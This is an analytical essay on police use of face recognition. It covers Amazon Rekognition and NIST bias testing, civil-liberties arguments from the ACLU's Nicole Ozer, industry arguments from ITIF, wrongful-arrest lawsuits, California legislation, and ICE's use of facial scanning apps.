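Amazon did not submit Rekognition for the 2019 study. Wood had explained in a January post that the service used several models and storage systems on AWS's own servers, and that nobody could download it for testing elsewhere. He said Amazon would welcome working with NIST on a way to test it. AWS revised that post on February 1 "to accurately reflect the current state of testing with NIST". After the study came out, Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, wrote that Amazon had "refused to participate – again".

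The technical obstacle was real, but it left the public without an independent comparison of Rekognition with its competitors. Even ITIF had suggested that NIST extend its program to cloud services. It is unclear whether Amazon has submitted anything since. AWS's published accuracy figures for face matching come from iBeta, an outside laboratory, rather than NIST.

### How the ACLU, Amazon and ITIF used the evidence

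Each of them cited the evidence accurately in some places and overstated it in others. After December 2019, ITIF had the most supporting evidence. Its report *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) argued that the best algorithms showed "vanishingly small differences" between groups, which is a fair reading of the NIST results for some search algorithms. But the title claimed more than the results supported, because most of the algorithms NIST tested did show differences, and the product a police force buys may not be one of the best.

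ITIF's earlier use of federal testing was weaker. In August 2019, the ACLU tested Amazon's Rekognition on photos of California legislators. Daniel Castro replied in ITIF's *ACLU Claims About Facial Recognition Are Misleading* that independent federal tests had "consistently shown" the technology to be highly accurate. But the federal results he cited came from other companies' products, so they could show that accurate face recognition exists but not that Rekognition was accurate.

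Amazon's Wood was right that errors in classifying gender do not measure errors in matching faces, but he used this to dismiss the audit's "false and misleading conclusions". He relied on unpublished company tests, which he presented as though they answered the question of bias in general.

The ACLU described the studies fairly but selectively. In *When it Comes to Facial Recognition*, Gerchick and Cagle (2024) correctly identified *Gender Shades* as a study of gender classification. They then mentioned the ACLU's test of Congress and wrote that later work by NIST and others showed "these problems persist", as if all these tests had examined the same problem. They cited an NEC algorithm that found the right person more than 98 percent of the time in some NIST tests but had over three times as many false matches for Black men as for white men, a good example of how a single score can hide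 a disparity. They did not mention that NIST had found no detectable disparity in another NEC algorithm.

They also wrote that false-match rates for West African women over 65 can be tens or hundreds of times those for young Eastern European men. They acknowledge only in an endnote that these figures, which are NIST's, compare extreme groups in one-to-one tests. NIST does say that such differences matter for search algorithms that work by making many one-to-one comparisons.

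The ACLU of Northern California also asked for more than the AI researchers, whose open letter called for an end to sales to police. In *ACLU Comment on Letter from Top A.I. Experts*, the organization's Matt Cagle welcomed the letter and demanded that companies stop selling face surveillance "to governments entirely", because of the power it gives governments to track people. The letter's technical arguments are not evidence for or against that demand.

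### From test photos to police photos

NIST has continued the tests under a new name, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. ROC (2025), an American vendor, announced in September that its new algorithm ranked among the world's most accurate in the evaluation, which by then covered more than 400 submissions and 24 datasets. ROC was advertising its own product, and its ranking is not evidence about Rekognition. Accuracy gains have not removed the demographic gaps everywhere. When Gerchick and Cagle consulted NIST's results in February 2024, one algorithm had a false-match rate 3,000 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 20 to 35. This was an extreme case from a one-to-one test.

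Gerchick and Cagle mainly argue that even excellent scores would not carry over to police work. NIST counts a search as successful if the right person appears anywhere on the list of candidates, but some police lists run to hundreds of faces, and an officer can still choose the wrong one. No laboratory has a particular county's database or can reproduce all the poor images that officers submit.

The NIST study supports them on the images. Grother and colleagues used no pictures from surveillance cameras or the internet, and said their results did not capture the differences such pictures might produce. Privacy SOS called the results a "best-case-scenario" and predicted that surveillance photos would only widen racial gaps. The border photos make this plausible for missed matches, but it remains a prediction for false matches. Grother and colleagues also disputed that their tests were unrealistic,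 noting that much official use involves standard portraits and that false matches differed between groups even in good photos. Their results therefore apply fairly well when police compare a new booking photo with old ones, but much less well when police run a search using a frame from a shop's camera.

Evidence from real use is scarce. Buolamwini told Congress that police in South Wales had reported a false-positive rate of 91 percent between May 2017 and March 2018, with more than 2,400 innocent people misidentified. This presumably means that 91 percent of the system's alerts were wrong, not that it misidentified 91 percent of the people it scanned. A system that rarely errs on any one face can still produce mostly false alerts if it scans large crowds for a few wanted people. Buolamwini added that American police departments did not have to publish such figures.

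NIST advised agencies to measure their own algorithm on their own images, and AWS likewise recommends that customers test Rekognition on their own content for each use. In Washington County, the only such test that Adzima described used 20 pictures.

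## If face recognition were accurate, should police be allowed to use it under rules?

More accurate software would mean fewer wrongful arrests, but it would not address Nicole Ozer's objection, which concerns what a government can do with correct identifications. Her argument is strong against systems that name everyone in a crowd or follow people around a city, but weaker against a single search for a murder suspect, where it depends on a prediction that police will not follow the rules. The record since 2018 gives that prediction some support, although the rules that failed were mostly weak.

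### Ozer's argument from rights

Ozer made her case over several years. In January 2019, more than 85 groups asked Amazon, Microsoft and Google not to sell face surveillance to governments, and the ACLU's press release, *Pressure Mounts on Amazon, Microsoft, and Google Against Selling Facial Recognition*, included a statement from her. In July 2024, she, Matt Cagle and Brady Hirsch published the ACLU of Northern California's guide for local policymakers, *Seeing Through Surveillance*.

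Ozer argues that a government that can put a name to any face in public can learn who joined a march or entered a mosque. She said in 2019 that the companies' choices would determine whether the next generation would "have to fear being tracked by the government" for protesting, worshipping or simply living their lives. She and her co-authors later added, citing the US Supreme Court, that such records reveal more together than separately. A year of pictures of a woman on the street, for example, could show which doctor she sees, which church she attends and who her friends are.

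She then said history had "clearly taught us" that governments would turn such tools on communities of color, religious minorities and immigrants. The 2024 guide gives examples. After the September 11 attacks, New York police sent undercover officers into Muslim neighborhoods to compile dossiers on people in cafes and bookstores, with no evidence of crime. In summer 2020, San Francisco police watched Black Lives Matter marches through a private camera network supposedly meant for retail theft and property crime. Neither example involves face recognition, so they support her by analogy. A closer example comes from a 2022 academic study, which found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had run face recognition on the driver's license photos of about a third of American adults.

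The last step in the argument is that nobody can undo the harm, as Ozer had said in 2018. A practical reason, according to the guide, is that once a city has collected information, "there is no foolproof way to immunize it from legal demands" by other states. If a city welcomes women seeking abortions, another state could use the city's camera records to prosecute them. Ozer therefore rejected what she called the "break then fix" approach, in which a company sells first and repairs the damage later. The coalition's letter to Amazon, published by Human Rights Watch (2019), concluded that the dangers "can only be fully addressed by stopping its use by governments." Ozer's organization signed the letter, though she did not sign personally.

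Ozer's colleagues are the ones who explicitly claim that a flawless system would still be dangerous. In *Once again, California refused to endorse face surveillance*, Cramer-Mowder (2024) wrote for the ACLU's California lobbying arm that "even perfectly accurate facial recognition is anti-democratic at its core." The national ACLU (2024) told federal agencies that the technology was "dangerous both when it fails and when it functions." The claim follows from Ozer's premises, because none of the three steps requires the software to make a mistake.

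More accurate face recognition would misidentify fewer people, but it would also expose more of the people who pass the camera. Suppose 5,000 people march past a police camera, and the state has a license photo of each. A poor system correctly identifies 3,000 of them and wrongly adds 500 people who were elsewhere, so anyone on the list can plausibly say that the software made a mistake. A system without errors identifies all 5,000 marchers and nobody else. The 500 are no longer misidentified, but no marcher can plausibly deny having been there, and after ten marches the police can tell regular marchers from occasional ones.

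### The case for regulated use

In an August 2018 letter, Michael Punke argued on Amazon's behalf that lawmakers should not ban the technology in advance and that government could set the confidence thresholds for police. A legal threshold would have settled much of the dispute over Amazon's default settings, because it would also have applied to Washington County, which used no threshold.

ITIF made a broader case that summer in *Banning Police Use of Facial Recognition Would Undercut Public Safety* (2018), arguing that the software needs only to do better than people do now. ITIF said the software was already faster, cheaper and more accurate than people, and that its racial disparities were generally small compared with well-documented human biases. It credited the software with helping to identify the suspect in the Capital Gazette shooting and with aiding victims of trafficking and child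 exploitation. It also complained that nobody knew what error rate the ACLU would accept, but if Ozer is right, no error rate would be low enough.

ITIF's comparison of the software with human recognition deserves to be taken seriously. Without software, a detective shows a picture to colleagues or asks a witness to pick from a set of photos. Both methods rely on fallible human recognition, and nobody proposes to ban eyewitness identification. If the software is better at the same task, a ban could leave more crimes unsolved and might even lead to more wrongful arrests.

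However, police often use the software to find a candidate, then ask a witness to pick from a photo lineup that includes that person. Tsukayama (2024) pointed out in *Weak “Guardrails” on Police Face Recognition Use Make Things Worse* that witnesses may well choose the people the software finds, because they look like the suspect. When the software picks an innocent man and the witness chooses him too, the witness may only be repeating the software's mistake.

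Evidence for the benefits is also thin. ITIF gave examples of benefits but not how often they occur, and the ACLU of Northern California guide cites a counterexample from New Orleans, where police use of face recognition led to no arrests in nine months and usually failed to identify suspects.

Other supporters of regulation wanted more than a threshold. Microsoft called for legislation, though the 2019 coalition judged its proposed safeguards "wholly inadequate". POGO proposed independent testing, human review and limits on how much weight a match could carry as evidence. It also signed the coalition's letter, so it apparently saw no conflict between asking Amazon to stop selling and asking lawmakers for rules. In *The Face of Criminality*, Jones (2026) proposed requiring warrants for face searches. Of these proposals, a warrant requirement comes closest to meeting Ozer's objection, because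 a judge could approve a search for one suspect and refuse a request to name everyone at a march.

### Does the argument against tracking rule out a single search?

The risk that police will identify protesters is not, by itself, a reason to oppose every face recognition search. A detective who has a picture of a killer and searches the county's booking photos once learns nothing about who went to a protest.

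One objection is that every search includes everyone in the database. Cagle (2023), in *Progress in the Fight Against Face Surveillance*, warned that the use of driver's license photos would put Californians in "a perpetual virtual lineup". This is a serious problem if the software makes mistakes, because a person with no arrest record could become a suspect by looking like someone else. The objection is much weaker if the software is accurate, since a driver whom the system compares with a killer and correctly rejects has lost very little.

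The better reason to oppose the single search is that police could use the same software and photos to identify the marchers, and only a rule prevents this. The objection therefore depends on whether such rules work.

Ozer's own work suggests that rules sometimes work. The California warrant law that she spearheaded covers electronic information, which can reveal a person's movements and associations at least as fully as a camera can. She and her co-authors wrote that residents had used this and similar state laws to stop illegal surveillance, and that the FBI had to deactivate about 3,000 GPS trackers after a Supreme Court ruling in 2012. If a warrant is enough protection for a phone's location history, it may also be enough for a face. One possible difference is that police usually need a phone company's help, and the company can insist on a warrant, whereas a department can search its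 own photos without involving anyone who could refuse.

The national ACLU has at times taken a more open position than its California colleagues. It called for a moratorium until Congress and the public had debated "what, if any, uses" to permit, which leaves room for a narrow exception.

### Arrests where a match was supposed to be only a lead

The most common safeguard is an instruction to treat a match as a lead, not as proof of identity. Several recent court cases involve officers who allegedly ignored that instruction.

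- **Florence, Kentucky.** Department policy let officers use face recognition only for leads. Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges that a detective, Ryan Kilmer, had him arrested for check fraud on the strength of a match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Kilmer denies wrongdoing.
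- **Reno, Nevada.** An officer testified in January 2026 that such an arrest required corroboration and that there was none against the man he had arrested, as the man's lawyers recount in a complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.
- **Jacksonville Beach, Florida.** Police used a match to reject the alibi of a man named Dillon, who said he had been more than 300 miles away, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. His lawyers allege in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the warrant application left out the poor quality of the image and a license plate search that showed no sign of his vehicles in the county.

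The Ohio case *Ohio v. Tolbert* tests the argument for allowing single searches where it is strongest, in a murder investigation. A search returned photos of several people, with a warning that the result was only a lead. The detective then told a judge that police had "received an identification" and did not mention the software, according to *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers of its brief to the court. Police searched Tolbert's home and found what they called the murder weapon. The trial judge excluded the evidence because of the omission, and prosecutors appealed, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. Whether or not Tolbert is guilty, the detective's omission put at risk the kind of prosecution that supporters of the technology most want to protect.

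Wessler (2024) argued in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that when officers look for more evidence, their extra steps, such as a photo lineup, can make an unreliable match worse. People who review the match itself may also miss errors, because the software is often more accurate than they are and tends to fail on hard cases, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes. ITIF's claim that software is more accurate than humans therefore weakens the case for human review, the safeguard that Amazon relied on.

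Ozer and her co-authors counted six wrongful arrests in 2024, all of Black people. By June 2026 CBS News put the number at over a dozen. Neither count gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many searches police run and because people without a good alibi may never clear their names. A single error can do serious harm. In July 2025 US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting. She spent months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

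Flawless software would have prevented the wrongful arrests, so they don't support the claim that accurate face recognition is dangerous, but they are evidence of how officers treat a rule. A defender of regulation can fairly reply that courts in Kentucky and Ohio did respond, and that detectives now have a reason to be more careful. But those courts could respond only because an arrest or a prosecution revealed the search. A marcher whom police identify but never charge may not find out, and so could not challenge the search in court. Courts are therefore much less able to enforce rules against the harm that most concerns Ozer than to enforce rules on arrests.

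### California's bans and failed bills

San Francisco's supervisors voted overwhelmingly in 2019 to ban city departments from using face recognition, as Guliani (2019) told Congress for the ACLU. By August 2023, according to Cagle, 20 American cities had prohibited face surveillance. There is little evidence on how well San Francisco's police have complied. Biometric Update's *ACLU takes aim at police use of FRT* says the city found its prohibition far from "surefire", but describes no violations. The ban doesn't cover neighboring counties or federal agencies, which could run a search and pass on the name.

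A ban is also a rule, so anyone who doubts that police obey rules has some reason to doubt that they would obey a ban. But compliance with a ban is easier to check, because any face recognition search by the department is a violation. Under regulation, someone has to find out what each search was for.

In 2019, California lawmakers also passed Phil Ting's bill banning face recognition in police body cameras, but the ban was for only three years. Cagle told Courthouse News that he objected to such cameras, however accurate, because body cameras were introduced to make police more accountable to the public. By August 2023 the ACLU of Northern California was supporting a new body-camera bill, AB 1034, which had passed the Assembly.

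That year it also helped defeat AB 642, whose sponsors presented it as a limit on face surveillance. According to Cagle, the bill would have allowed searches of driver's license photos and approved real-time camera networks across whole communities. If Cagle is right, the bill would have legalized the tracking that Ozer feared.

Ting also wrote AB 1814, a 2024 bill that would have required officers to have some reason for an arrest beyond a face recognition match. Cramer-Mowder objected that almost all the known wrongful arrests had happened in places with the same requirement. Tsukayama, writing for EFF, noted that a photo lineup based on the match would have counted as the additional reason, and that the bill would have let police search outside databases, including Clearview AI's collection of pictures taken from social media. More than 70 groups opposed the bill, and it failed in a Senate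 committee that August.

These are good objections to AB 1814, but they do not show that stricter rules would fail. Tsukayama herself cited stricter rules, which Detroit's police agreed to after the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. The police may not arrest anyone based only on a match, or on a match plus the lineup that follows it, and prosecutors and defense lawyers must be told of any use of the software in a case that leads to charges. These rules deal with both the lineup problem and the secrecy in the Ohio case.

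The bill's defeat also left California without the ban its opponents wanted. Supporters had argued that some limits were better than none. Cramer-Mowder replied that the technology was in "a legal grey area" and that official approval would have made it "open season". She may be right that legal uncertainty holds some departments back. But people arrested in cities without a ban were left with one less protection than they would have had under the bill.

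She also criticized the bill's focus on false arrests because she thought it implied that every other use was safe. Yet her own side had campaigned alongside people whom police had wrongly arrested. Their stories were persuasive, but they were about mistakes, so they would be less persuasive if the software improved.

### Immigration enforcement since 2025

The strongest recent evidence for Ozer's prediction comes from federal immigration agencies. In July 2025, Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* described agents using technology built for the border to identify migrants and activists on American streets. Agents now carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans a person's face and searches several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that agents used the app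 in Minneapolis in early 2026, during a campaign that the city estimates led to 4,000 arrests. The article is an opinion piece by critics of the campaign, and it is unclear from the city's figure how many arrests began with a scan.

The technology is also spreading to local police. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that ICE planned to give an app that checks immigration status by face to potentially more than a thousand agencies. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported that some local police already had access to such an app that June.

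This is close to what Ozer warned of in 2019. The government had the technology for one purpose and found another, and immigrants were among the first people affected. Accuracy does not settle whether that is wrong. Someone who supports the enforcement would want the app to be as accurate as possible, partly because a correct match could spare a citizen from detention. Someone who thinks agents should not check people's status on the street at all would see a more accurate app as making the problem worse.

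It also shows the limits of both remedies. The ACLU warned in 2024 that exceptions for vague categories such as "national security" encourage agencies to relabel their work to avoid the rules, and it asked for protections that would cover every law enforcement use. A local ban like San Francisco's would presumably stop a city officer from using the ICE app, but it does not bind federal agents in the city.
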